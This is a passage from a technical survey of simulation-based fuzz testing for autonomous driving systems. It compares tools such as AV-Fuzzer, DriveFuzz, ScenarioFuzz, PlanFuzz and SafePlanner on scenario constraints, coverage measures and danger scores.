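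In the same study, AutoFuzz found 37 distinct violations and AV-Fuzzer found 7, but scenoRITA used a lightweight simulation built into Apollo, so it could run 75,900 scenarios, compared with 2,651 for AV-Fuzzer and 500 for AutoFuzz. scenoRITA found one distinct violation for every 66 scenarios, and AutoFuzz found one for every 14. Much of scenoRITA's lead therefore came from speed. Its variety still matters, because it took the ego vehicle to places the other tools never reached. On the San Francisco map, it covered all 91 junctions, while AV-Fuzzer stayed on one straight lane. scenoRITA also exposed a map error that made Apollo stop indefinitely, and Apollo's developers accepted the correction.

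### Building scenarios from the road map

ScenarioFuzz, a tool by Wang and colleagues, gets valid positions and routes from the map before mutation starts. It reads the map's road network, groups the traffic lights to find junctions with lights, and groups the remaining points into other stretches of road. Each group becomes a seed that lists the possible positions, the paths between them, and the nearby signs. Processing five CARLA maps took 223 seconds.

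Mutation then chooses among these positions and paths, so cars start on roads and follow existing routes. In the first cycle ScenarioFuzz picks values at random. In later cycles it takes the scenario with the worst driving so far and changes each value by at most five small steps. Unlike DriveFuzz, it can therefore still adjust road users from earlier cycles.

ScenarioFuzz produces 100 mutants in each cycle but runs only three. A graph neural network, which works on points and the links between them, chooses the three. The points are positions on the road, with labels for traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and the links are the paths that road users will take. The network estimates the chance of a violation from this graph and the weather, and it learns from the results after every thousand runs.

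Wang and colleagues tested ScenarioFuzz on six driving systems and found on average 103% more failing scenarios than DriveFuzz did in the same time. The gain ranged from 19% on Autoware to 165% on CARLA's Basic Agent. Part of the gain came from shorter drives, since a seed covers one junction or stretch of road instead of a route across town. When the researchers gave DriveFuzz the new seeds without the other improvements, it did almost as well as ScenarioFuzz on one system, Transfuser, but gained little on Behavior Agent.

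The network was a rather weak predictor. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with the actual results. Its Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities, was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would get under the usual definition. A weak ranking can still help when it picks three candidates out of 100, and Wang and colleagues found more failures in Autoware with the network than without it.

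Both this network and AutoFuzz's learn from past runs which scenarios end in violations, but neither checks whether a scenario is fair. If a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment reliably causes a collision, the network will tend to rank such scenarios highly, whether or not a careful driver could have stopped. The constraints therefore have to exclude unfair scenarios before the network ranks them.

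Car parks need another method because they have few lanes to follow. *APSFuzz* (Bu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the ego vehicle will take much the same path as in the previous run. For another car, it chooses random start and end points, has a parking planner compute a realistic route between them, and checks whether the route meets the ego vehicle's. If not, it tries again, up to 10 times. For a pedestrian, it picks a point on the ego vehicle's path and draws a straight line through it. During the run, it makes an encounter likely by adjusting the other road user's speed so that both reach the point where their paths meet at about the same time.

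### Tight and loose constraints

Any limit on mutations also excludes some real events. In scenoRITA, pedestrians are between 0.97 and 1.87 metres tall and move no faster than 10.5 km/h, so it would replace the values for a very tall adult, a sprinter or someone lying on the road. Every road user must also travel in the direction of traffic, which excludes drivers on the wrong side. As written, this rule applies to pedestrians too, so it would exclude a person stepping across a lane.

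ScenarioFuzz uses different speed ranges from scenoRITA. Its pedestrians can reach 14.4 km/h, but its scripted vehicles drive at only 11 to 36 km/h. Vehicles in scenoRITA can reach 110 km/h. A pedestrian running at 12 km/h is therefore valid in ScenarioFuzz but not in scenoRITA, while a car at 50 km/h is valid only in scenoRITA.

These choices affect which bugs a tool can find. Wang and colleagues found that Autoware's laser scanning missed objects below a certain height, including children and people lying on the ground. scenoRITA's minimum height of 0.97 metres rules out the person on the ground. This matters less for scenoRITA itself, because it bypasses the sensors and gives Apollo everyone's exact position. But a tester who copied its limits into a simulator with full sensors would miss this bug.

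AV-Fuzzer's loose constraints let it generate collisions that reveal no bugs. In one 12-hour run by Huai and colleagues, 190 of its 570 scenarios ended in a collision. In 69 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the ego vehicle, and in the other 121, another vehicle changed lanes recklessly. Huai and colleagues judged the other vehicle fully responsible in all 190.

Useless collisions take up simulation and review time, but a person can recognise and discard them, whereas nothing in the results shows when a constraint has excluded a real event. This is a reason to prefer somewhat loose constraints, with a stricter check after the run. scenoRITA partly works this way. Its road users follow paths computed before the run and do not react to the ego vehicle, so some drive into it from behind. The collision oracle ignores those cases, along with collisions in which the other vehicle was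 changing lanes.

Checking afterwards means running a full simulation for every scenario that fails the check, while checking beforehand usually takes less time. AutoFuzz took about 10 seconds to generate a batch of 50 scenarios and over half an hour to simulate them. The gap can narrow on large maps. On the largest one, scenoRITA took 25 seconds to generate and check a scenario and work out everyone's movements, compared with 42 seconds to run it.

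### Scenarios written by language models

Recent tools use large language models to write scenarios from plain English descriptions. Many of them produce programs in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes that simulators such as CARLA can run. Here too, the first question is whether the file loads. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models for this task, cites earlier success rates ranging from 9% for a model given no examples to 99.9% for a small model with special training. The systems worked on different sets of descriptions, so these rates are not directly comparable.

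In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same 123 descriptions, taken from crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a CARLA driving benchmark. With a plain request, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced no programs that ran. When the researchers had it write one component at a time and added Scenic's syntax rules, worked examples, step-by-step instructions and similar pieces of existing code to the request, 76% of the programs ran. Also adding passages from Scenic's documentation reduced this to 57%. Two earlier methods reached 30% and 16% with the same model, and every open model the researchers tried stayed below 2%.

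A human evaluator then compared the scenarios that ran with their descriptions. The road layout matched with a score of 91%, but the other road users and objects scored only 58%. That low score is a problem for testing, because the movements of other road users usually decide whether a collision was avoidable. Multiplying the average match by the share of programs that ran gives an overall score of 58%. The evaluation measured agreement with the description, and a scenario can match closely even if its traffic behaves oddly.

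Bug2Scenario, a tool by Cao and colleagues, starts from a failure that DriveFuzz has found and produces variations of it for later retesting. The language model only proposes changes in general terms, such as moving a car or changing the weather. Fixed rules turn the proposals into coordinates and write the file, and further checks look for road users outside the road or overlapping the ego vehicle. All 360 files produced using six language models had valid syntax. When the simulator ran them, 10 failed while it was placing the road users, another 10 hung, and many other runs left incomplete recordings.

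Reviewers then checked 180 of the variations for the original cause of failure. They confirmed it in 65 and found partial evidence in 34. When the language models received only a summary of the scenario and the type of violation, without an analysis of the cause, reviewers confirmed the original cause in 53 of 180. The difference is too small to rule out chance. Fixed rules solved most of the loading problem, but keeping a mutated scenario relevant to the same bug remained difficult.

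Language models can also add disturbances to existing scenarios. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026), a language model refines a scenario template and adds conditions such as fog, rain or darkness. The tool runs each scenario with and without the disturbance and compares the results. This is a useful check on fairness, because a collision that happens in both runs cannot be due to the disturbance. In a simple highway simulator, the full tool found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, while a version without the comparison or the coordination between its parts found 12. Both versions used the language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

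Plausible behaviour is the hardest level to check automatically. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that language models may produce scenarios with correct syntax that make no sense in traffic. One option is to ask a language model whether a scenario looks realistic. The tool DriveRLR tests how reliable these judgements are by making small changes that keep a scenario realistic and measuring how much the models' assessments change (*A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (2025)). If moving a car by half a metre changes a model's assessment from realistic to unrealistic, the model is a poor filter for a fuzzer, which makes changes of that size all the time.

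## Can code coverage guide a driving fuzzer?

After each run, a coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL checks whether the program ran any code for the first time. In a complete driving system, almost every drive soon runs only code that earlier drives have already run, even while new violations keep appearing. Code coverage works better inside the planning module, where many driving decisions are ordinary branches in a program. Other researchers still save inputs that produce something new, as AFL does, but look for novelty outside the code, for example in the parts of the map that the car has driven over.

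### Why most drives run the same code

Which parts of an image decoder run depends largely on the file's contents. For instance, if a file has no colour table, the decoder skips the code that reads colour tables. A driving system instead repeats the same cycle, from sensing to steering, throughout a drive. Apollo's perception module typically receives ten frames a second from each sensor, according to *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024), so it processes about 300 frames per sensor in a 30-second drive. Within a few drives, the car has followed another vehicle, stopped at a light and turned at a junction, so later drives mostly run the same code on different numbers.

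Collisions often depend on those numbers. If the planner brakes when it estimates that an obstacle is too close, the same braking code runs whether the estimate is correct or five metres too long. With the longer estimate the car brakes too late, but a coverage tool records only that the braking code ran. In bug 15 from DriveFuzz's list, Autoware's bumper hits an object beside a path that the planner judged to be clear. Code coverage would probably miss this bug, because the planner would run the same check and get the same result at an empty junction.

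Kim and colleagues add that a driving system consists of many small programs, called nodes, which run side by side and exchange messages. The content of the messages affects the car's behaviour more than the order in which each node runs its code. If perception sends planning a wrong distance, both may run normal code while the car drives into something.

Having many programs also makes coverage harder to measure. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) covers fuzzing several independently developed components at once, such as the Linux kernel and a device's firmware. It points out that a fuzzer has to measure coverage the same way for every component, because feedback with different levels of detail is hard to combine.

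Neural networks are the extreme case. A typical network multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, in the same order for every image. What it has learned is in the weights, which are data, not code, so it runs the same instructions whether it detects a pedestrian or misses one. The first branch that depends on the result usually comes afterwards, when the program checks whether the network's confidence is high enough to report an object. Both outcomes of that check will probably occur within seconds of starting the first drive.

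Autoware's tests follow the same division. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) found that Autoware's developers had written runnable tests for eight of its ten modules. The exceptions were perception and sensing, whose performance depends more on learned models and sensors than on code logic.

In a driving system, AFL's jump counts would mostly reflect how long the drive lasted, though they might distinguish two drives that run the same lines. The original AFL stores each count in a single byte, which returns to zero after 255. A jump that occurs ten times a second would occur 250 times in a 25-second drive and 300 times in a 30-second drive, and AFL would record the 300 as 44. It might therefore save the longer drive as new, even if the car had only waited five seconds longer at a light. After enough drives of different lengths, every range of counts would have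 come up, and the counts would no longer help tell drives apart.

### What happened when researchers measured it

Kim and colleagues measured Autoware's code coverage during six hours of testing with DriveFuzz. They used gcov, a standard tool that records which parts of a C or C++ program have run. Coverage quickly levelled off at about 32%. After that, the car still drove through new parts of the map and behaved in new ways, and some of its drives ended in collisions or speeding violations.

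The 32% is hard to interpret because the total includes code that no drive in the experiment could have run, such as the graphical interface, visualisation tools and unused controllers. If such code made up 60% of the total, for example, the test would have covered 80% of the reachable code. But a fuzzer only checks whether a run reached new code, so the flattening of the curve matters more than the percentage covered. Once the curve had flattened, AFL's rule would have saved almost none of the later drives, even those that came close to a violation.

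A larger gap is that the experiment did not include a coverage-guided fuzzer. Kim and colleagues note that AFL cannot be applied directly to Autoware, so they measured coverage while DriveFuzz chose scenarios by its own danger score. A fuzzer that saved every scenario that ran a new line of code might have exceeded 32% coverage. The result also comes from only one driving system and six hours of testing.

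In a broader comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen ran five fuzzers against three driving systems and gave each fuzzer ten hours per set of starting scenarios. Two of the systems, InterFuser and LMDrive, were end-to-end. InterFuser is a neural network whose output passes through a safety controller, and LMDrive is built on a large language model. The third system was Autoware.

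For each end-to-end system, the fuzzers' coverage differed by at most 0.05 percentage points, or fewer than ten lines of code. Yang and colleagues traced one of these differences in InterFuser. DriveFuzz, unlike AV-Fuzzer, had reached a few lines that replace a missing compass reading with a number. The reading was missing because of a known bug in the CARLA simulator, and running those lines had no effect on the driving. Yet the average number of distinct violations found in InterFuser ranged from 27 to 85 across the fuzzers.

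The results for Autoware were less uniform. The table gives averages over two sets of starting scenarios on one CARLA map. SAMOTA is a search tool that uses fast approximate models to save simulation time, and TM-Fuzzer adds and removes traffic around the ego vehicle during the drive. Map coverage is the share of points, spaced 5 metres apart along the roads, that the ego vehicle visited.

| Fuzzer | Code coverage | Map coverage | Distinct violations |
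|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOTA | 13.35% | 69.54% | 17.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 13.35% | 50.89% | 20.5 |
| DriveFuzz | 13.35% | 90.94% | 23 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 14.30% | 91.81% | 33 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 13.70% | 97.10% | 36 |

TM-Fuzzer and ScenarioFuzz ran the most code and found the most violations, but most of the extra code has little to do with driving. All five fuzzers covered the same share of the perception module (58.53%) and of the control module (25.00%). In the planning module, ScenarioFuzz covered 11.16% and the other four covered 11.12%. The fuzzers differed mainly in how much of the system management code they covered. TM-Fuzzer's extra lines there belong to programs that monitor the computer's processes and graphics card and raise an alert when something is wrong.

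Yang and colleagues conclude that code coverage is a poor measure of how well a driving fuzzer performs. They explain that none of the five fuzzers tries to increase coverage when choosing what to mutate. Coverage did not predict the number of violations among these fuzzers, but one that sought out new code might still find failures that the others miss. The researchers encourage others to build such a fuzzer for modular systems. About 11% of Autoware's planning code was covered after ten hours, so much remains to explore, although some of it may serve functions that these tests never switch on.

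### Using the planner's code as a guide

The planners in Apollo and Autoware consist largely of hand-written rules, so a branch in the code can correspond to a decision on the road, such as whether to stop. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this link in PlanFuzz, a tool that looks for harmless objects that make a car stop or give up a manoeuvre unnecessarily. For example, a cardboard box beside the road should not keep a car from driving down an empty lane.

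PlanFuzz uses directed fuzzing, which steers tests toward chosen places in the code instead of trying to reach as much code as possible. The tester marks the places in the planner's code that lead to the unwanted decision, such as the line that orders a stop, and the tool measures how close each test came to reaching one of them. Marking the places took a researcher who knew the code less than an hour.

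PlanFuzz also avoids running a simulator for every test. It takes recorded inputs to the planner, adds objects such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other cars, and runs only the planner on the result. Before each run, it adjusts any object that would give the car a real reason to stop, for instance by moving a box from the lane to the nearest spot outside it. If the planner still stops the car, PlanFuzz reports a failure.

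One of the failures shows what the code adds. Apollo 5.0 kept a buffer of 0.4 metres from every stationary object and needed a free width of 2.11 metres, the width of the car. Suppose a lane is 2.7 metres wide and a box stands 0.3 metres outside it on either side. The buffers extend 0.1 metres into the lane from each side and leave 2.5 metres, so the car drives on. It also drives on if the boxes stand 0.2 metres outside the lane, which leaves 2.3 metres. At 0.1 metres, only 2.1 metres are left, so Apollo treats the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car then stops permanently, although the lane is empty.

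Ordinary code coverage would not help a fuzzer find this failure. The tests at 0.3 and 0.2 metres take the same branches, so AFL would not keep the second. PlanFuzz also uses the numbers that the program compares, much as libFuzzer does in ordinary programs. The free width is 0.39 metres above the limit in the test at 0.3 metres, but only 0.19 metres above it in the test at 0.2 metres. The second test is therefore closer to the failure, so PlanFuzz mutates it further.

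PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight of them could keep the car from reaching its destination. In one, Apollo adds a bicycle parked off the road near a stop sign to its list of road users who arrived at the junction first. Since the bicycle never moves, the car waits forever. Wan and colleagues also staged three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving system. In one, Autoware stopped about 10 metres in front of two boxes and was still there half an hour later.

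To measure the value of the code feedback, the researchers replaced it with random sampling and repeated the searches, with ten runs per setting. The average time to find a vulnerability rose 4.5-fold, from 46 to 208 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the blocked lane in Apollo, which took 165 seconds to find with the feedback and 1,278 without it. For the other eight vulnerabilities, the average rose 2.4-fold, from about 32 to 74 seconds.

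Random sampling still found all nine vulnerabilities within the 24-hour limit, so in this experiment the feedback saved time but found no additional vulnerabilities. The comparison used only starting inputs from which PlanFuzz had already found something. A general-purpose mutation tool with neither the code feedback nor the rules for placing objects found none of the nine in 24 hours. A version with the code feedback but without the placement rules found all of them, about 3.6 times more slowly than the full tool.

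*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool for Apollo's planner from a different group than DriveFuzz, does report code coverage. Apollo 7.0 divides driving into 14 scenes, such as following a lane, stopping at a stop sign or turning right at a traffic light. *SafePlanner* extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code and tested 30 of them, leaving out the others mostly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary information. Combining the tested transitions with different movements of one other car gave 712 starting scenarios.

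The researchers chose the starting scenarios partly by code coverage, adding seeds that increased it, and then used a danger score to guide the mutations. In 520 of 20,635 tests, the car collided, stayed stuck, or failed to complete the trip or an emergency manoeuvre. The researchers traced these failures to 15 causes, and when they patched four of them, the failures disappeared.

One of the causes shows why transitions between scenes are worth testing. A car fails to change lanes before a right turn at a stop sign, so Apollo calculates a new route, which clears its planning history. Because the front of the car has already crossed the stop line, Apollo now classifies the situation as ordinary lane following. Apollo makes cars stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of them, and only the stop-sign scene can remove the wall at a stop sign, so the car never moves again. A tester who varies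 only the speed and position of other cars could easily miss this bug, because it depends on the order of the scenes.

SafePlanner covered 83.63% of the functions in the parts of the planner that Kim, Han and colleagues measured. It also reached 63.22% decision coverage, the share of possible outcomes of the program's checks that occurred at least once. These figures are not comparable to the 11% for Autoware's planning module because they leave out unreachable code, code that runs only under other settings, and situations that the researchers had decided not to test.

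Coverage also helped find gaps in the tests. At a right turn with a traffic light, Apollo's plan has three stages: stop, creep forward and cross the junction. Coverage data showed that the creeping stage had never run. Apollo skips that stage when the car pulls away faster than a set threshold, which it always did in these tests. Because code that never runs cannot cause violations, a list of violations could not have revealed this gap.

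Kim, Han and colleagues ran four versions of the tool for nine hours each. The full version found ten distinct bugs. The tool found seven with random starting scenarios, seven with the search switched off, and four with both changes. The scenarios derived from Apollo's code therefore seem to have helped about as much as the search. But three bugs is a small difference, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the seeds the researchers had added for coverage.

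### Covering the map instead

Coverage can refer to things other than code. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe coverage criteria as a structured way to decide which inputs to test and when to stop. Any list of things worth reaching can serve this purpose if testers can check which of them each run reached.

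*Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, by a team at Baidu, copies AFL's rule most closely. It divides a rectangle of the map into blocks of 1 by 1 metre and records which blocks the ego vehicle drives over. The fuzzer keeps a scenario to mutate later only if the run touches a block that no earlier run has touched. The blocks replace AFL's table of jumps, and the fuzzer can likewise check them without judging how well the car drove.

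The researchers tested this on Apollo 5.0 at one junction in a simulated San Francisco. The rectangle measured about 124 by 62 metres, or roughly 7,700 blocks, some of which the car could never reach. Each mutation changed the positions of the other vehicles. In 40 simulated drives, the fuzzer covered clearly more blocks than AV-Fuzzer or a random search did. It also found two collisions and one near-collision, while AV-Fuzzer found one near-collision and the random search found nothing.

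In one of the collisions, the car hit a traffic cone on a double yellow line at 11 km/h. Vehicles were stopped ahead of the car and to its right, so Apollo chose the lane on the left. It did not check what kind of line separated the two lanes, and planned a path into oncoming traffic. Apollo's developers confirmed and fixed the flaws the tool found.

The experiment is too small to settle whether covering more road leads to finding more bugs. It used one junction and 40 drives per method, and a difference of two collisions could be due to luck. The method could plausibly help, though, because a car that leaves its usual path, as in the cone collision, touches new blocks. The rule therefore favours scenarios that force the car to swerve or change lanes.

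But the rule ignores everything except position. If the car drives down the same line at 30 km/h and then at 50 km/h, the second run adds no blocks. A run in which the car passes within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian without swerving also adds none, so the fuzzer would discard the near miss. Block size also affects which drives count as new. With blocks of 10 centimetres, almost every drive would, and with blocks of 10 metres, almost none would after the first few. The researchers chose 1 metre for simplicity and left the best size for later work.

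The map coverage that Yang and colleagues measured is coarser, because it records progress along the road but not the car's position within the lane. It tracked the number of violations much better than code coverage did. With InterFuser, averaged over the two maps they used, TM-Fuzzer covered 72% of the points and found the most distinct violations (85), while SAMOTA covered 8% and found the fewest (27). For both InterFuser and LMDrive, ranking the five fuzzers by map coverage gives the same order as ranking them by violations. For Autoware, only the bottom two, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA, change places.

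Part of this agreement comes from how Yang and colleagues counted violations. They counted two violations of the same type as one only if they happened within 30 metres and 10 seconds of each other, so a fuzzer that sends the car to more places has more chances to add to its total. The fuzzers also differ in other ways. ScenarioFuzz, for example, can change the ego vehicle's route, which both takes the car to new places and exposes it to new situations. None of the five fuzzers used map coverage to choose scenarios, so the comparison supports map coverage as a measure of a finished test but not yet as a guide for the search.

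### Covering behaviour, surroundings and neurons

Other substitutes depend on what happens on the road as well as where it happens. BehAVExplor, a driving fuzzer, groups runs by how the ego vehicle behaved and counts a run as new if it fits no existing group. A run on a street that earlier runs already used could then be worth keeping because the car braked hard. PhysCov measures the part of the car's surroundings that its sensors cover and that it could physically reach. A van that stops in the car's path changes this measurement, but a van behind a wall does not.

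Both approaches could keep a near miss that the block rule would discard. As with block size, though, the tester still has to decide how much two runs must differ to count as distinct. If the groups are too fine, the fuzzer keeps almost every run, and if they are too broad, it discards the small changes that lead step by step to a collision.

For neural networks, the usual substitute for code coverage is neuron coverage, which records which of the network's units, called neurons, became active. Pham and colleagues use it in SimsV, a fuzzer that looks for weaknesses in Apollo's perception module and then checks whether they affect the whole car. SimsV measures coverage in two networks, one that detects obstacles in camera images and one that detects them in laser measurements. It counts a neuron as active when its average output exceeds a threshold, and combines the results from every frame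 of the drive.

Computing this measure takes so much processing that, at normal speed, Apollo would skip frames and detect obstacles incorrectly. Pham and colleagues therefore run the simulator at one-fifth speed, so a 30-second drive takes two and a half minutes.

SimsV found severe problems in Apollo 7.0, including collisions, but this alone does not show that activating more neurons leads to more failures. A neuron can become active for the first time during a safe drive, and a network can miss a pedestrian while using only neurons that earlier tests had already activated. Neuron coverage may also level off as code coverage does, because a 30-second drive gives every neuron about 300 chances per sensor to pass the threshold.

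Pham and colleagues therefore also tried a more direct signal, how well Apollo's list of obstacles matches the true list, which the simulator provides. A scenario in which Apollo overlooks a parked car is worth mutating further even if it adds no coverage of any kind, because the error could lead to a collision.

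## How does a fuzzer steer towards danger?

Most driving fuzzers choose what to mutate next using a danger score, which measures how close a run came to a violation. Such a fuzzer keeps a scenario that nearly ended in a collision even if it closely resembles many earlier ones, whereas AFL keeps inputs that reached new code, regardless of how close the program came to crashing.

This makes driving fuzzers more like search-based testing and directed fuzzing. In search-based testing, the tester defines a number and an algorithm looks for the input that minimises or maximises it. Directed fuzzing, which PlanFuzz uses, tries to reach marked places in the code. It typically measures a run's distance from them in steps through the code, and generates more mutations from the seeds that came closest. In a driving fuzzer, the target is an event on the road, and the distance is in metres or seconds.

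### Near misses and valleys

An ordinary program usually gives no warning before it crashes. Suppose a program crashes when it reads past the hundredth byte of a block. A run that reads 99 bytes ends as normally as one that reads 10, so the crash oracle gives the fuzzer no reason to prefer either. In a driving simulation, the fuzzer can measure how close a run came to a collision. If the ego vehicle passes a pedestrian with 2 metres to spare, and with 1 metre after a mutation, the search is probably heading the right way. The fuzzer can use this distance to guide its search without access to the vehicle's code.

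A fuzzer guided by a danger score lacks AFL's protection against repetition. AFL does not add inputs that only repeat known behaviour to its corpus, but a danger score can rate the twentieth copy of a collision as highly as the first. If all possible scenarios form a landscape in which lower ground means more danger, a search that only goes downhill ends at the bottom of the valley it started in, which is called a local optimum. The bottom may be a near miss that no small change turns into a collision, or a collision that the fuzzer has already found many times. The search cannot reach other valleys because it would have to pass through safer scenarios first.

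### AV-Fuzzer's safety potential

AV-Fuzzer, which Li, Li and colleagues introduced in *AV-FUZZER* (2020), uses a danger score called safety potential:

safety potential = free distance − stopping distance

The free distance is the farthest the car can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance is the distance it needs to stop with the strongest braking that is still comfortable.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 4 m/s², this is 400/8 = 50 metres. With 60 metres free, the safety potential is +10. If another car then cuts in and leaves only 35 metres, the safety potential drops to −15.

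A negative value means that comfortable braking is no longer enough, but a collision isn't certain. Braking at about 5.7 m/s² would stop the car within 35 metres, and the car that cut in will usually keep moving, which leaves more room. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the same gap can be harmless at a lower speed. At 10 m/s the car needs only 12.5 metres to stop, which gives a value of +22.5.

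AV-Fuzzer calculates the safety potential four times a second, both along the direction of travel and sideways, and takes the lowest value of the run as the scenario's score. The paper's formulas minimise this score, but its description of selection says that the scenarios with the highest scores survive. Only minimising the score fits the aim of finding collisions, so a low score here means a dangerous run.

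### How AV-Fuzzer searches

The tester chooses the road and the starting positions. A scenario is then a list of manoeuvres for each of the other cars, such as "speed up to 25 m/s, move to the left lane, slow down to 10 m/s". AV-Fuzzer improves these lists with a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines and changes the better ones:

1. Create a population of random scenarios in which everyone is safe at the start.
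2. Simulate each scenario and calculate its score.
3. Draw the scenarios for the next generation at random, with better odds for the more dangerous ones.
4. With a probability of 0.4, swap a car, along with its whole list of manoeuvres, between two scenarios. This step is called crossover.
5. With a probability of 0.3, replace one randomly chosen manoeuvre with another. This is the mutation.
6. Return to step 2.

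Li and colleagues tried several probabilities and kept the pair that led to violations fastest. The random draw in step 3 gives even a fairly safe scenario some chance of surviving. This helps because the scenario may contain a car whose manoeuvres become dangerous when combined with another car's.

In one example, a car overtakes the ego vehicle and leaves little space in front of it. If a mutation makes the overtaking car faster, the gap grows and the safety potential rises, so the fuzzer will probably drop the scenario. If a mutation makes the car slower, the ego vehicle has less time and space to react, and the fuzzer is likely to keep the scenario.

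AV-Fuzzer has two additions for dealing with valleys in the score, one of which is a local fuzzer. When the genetic algorithm finds a scenario with a low score, AV-Fuzzer pauses the algorithm and starts the local fuzzer, which fills a new population with copies of that scenario, doubles the mutation rate and runs for five generations. If the local fuzzer finds a more dangerous scenario, that scenario replaces the original when the genetic algorithm resumes. Li and colleagues credit the local fuzzer with a 1.8-fold change in the average time per violation. They wrote that removing it made the search faster, but they present this as evidence that it helps, so the wording is presumably a slip.

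The other addition is a restart. If the score stops improving on the average of the last five generations, AV-Fuzzer generates 1,000 random scenarios and works out the paths the other cars would take. It keeps the scenarios whose paths differ most from all those it has already tried. This needs no simulation time because it compares only planned paths. The restart is the only step that rewards novelty, and it considers only how the other cars move, so two very different sets of paths may still expose the same mistake by the ego vehicle.

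### Thirteen violations, five types

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator, on a freeway and on a city road. They compared AV-Fuzzer with a random search and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for failures. Each method had 10 hours on each road. A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so each method had time for only about 330 runs across the two roads.

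| Method | Violations, freeway (10 hours) | Violations, city (10 hours) | Total | Types found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Random search | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers sorted the 13 violations into five types by the cars' paths and the likely flaw in Apollo. In one type, a slow car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane and Apollo doesn't predict it. In the case they examined, Apollo estimated the other car's speed at 0 m/s when it was moving at 4.56 m/s. In another type, Apollo detects two cars driving side by side as a single car in the next lane, and accelerates into the one in its own lane.

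Li and colleagues then let AV-Fuzzer run for another 180 hours. It found 46 more violations, for a total of 59, all variants of the same five types. The rate fell from one violation every hour and a half to one every four hours. Li and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that the search had found what there was to find on these two roads. Their data would look the same if the search had kept returning to the same five valleys, and a later experiment on Apollo suggests that the valleys affect what the search finds.

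### What AV-Fuzzer cannot reach

Kim and colleagues argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 bugs DriveFuzz found. They based this on reading AV-Fuzzer's source code and did not run the tool. In the version they read, AV-Fuzzer moves two other cars, which always start from the same positions, and it detects only collisions between vehicles. DriveFuzz varies much more of the scenario and reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's collision types.

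They also object that the score cannot guide the search to failures that involve no other road user, such as skidding on a puddle. Kim and colleagues describe AV-Fuzzer's score as a plain distance, but the published formula also accounts for speed, through the stopping distance. Even that formula would not guide the search to the skid, because the free distance stays large on an empty road.

The figure of 26 therefore reflects the narrow input and narrow oracle as well as the score. Even a perfect score would not help find many of the missed bugs. For instance, Autoware loses track of its position under bridges, and a fuzzer that always starts on the same stretch of road will never drive it under one.

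### Learning the score

DriveFuzz and AV-Fuzzer both score a whole drive by a few totals and minimums, losing the timing of events. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a car going straight on at a T-junction. It brakes for a car turning left in front of it, 5 metres away, and then for a car turning right, 7 metres away. A score that keeps only the smallest distance records the 5 metres and ignores the second encounter, although a slight change in timing might turn the second encounter into a collision.

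Their tool, SimADFuzz, replaces the formula with a neural network that estimates the probability of a violation from the position, speed, acceleration and heading of every vehicle throughout the drive. Yang and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 short drives. The tool combines this estimate with three other measures: the smallest distance to another vehicle, the number of distinct violations, and a prediction based on the shape of the road. It gives priority to a scenario if no other scenario does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A drive with an unusually close pass can therefore be kept alongside one that the network rates as more dangerous. Because the tool doesn't add the measures up, the tester needs no weights such as the constant in DriveFuzz's formula.

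When it mutates a scenario, SimADFuzz also removes cars that moved less than 10 metres during the drive, such as one stuck at a red light, and cars that only moved away from the ego vehicle. It replaces them with new cars on random routes and starts pedestrians within 20 metres of the ego vehicle.

Yang and colleagues ran four fuzzers for six hours each on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator. SimADFuzz found 35 distinct violations, TM-Fuzzer 26, DriveFuzz 18 and AV-Fuzzer 3. Only four of SimADFuzz's violations were collisions; 20 were lane invasions, and in the other 11 the car got stuck. SimADFuzz covered 61% of the map, compared with 14% for DriveFuzz and 3% for AV-Fuzzer. This wider coverage probably explains part of its lead, because the researchers counted violations in different places separately.

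Comparing versions of SimADFuzz better isolates the effect of steering. In three hours, the full tool found 24 distinct violations, while a version that selected and mutated scenarios at random found 14.

### Looking for conflicts before collisions

Even with a better danger score, the search can keep finding the same kind of collision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, plotted 100 consecutive runs of AV-Fuzzer and found that nearly all its collisions were of one type. They explain that the genetic algorithm keeps choosing the few scenarios with the closest approaches as parents, and these resemble one another. It discards scenarios in which the cars are still far apart, even those that could develop into a different collision.

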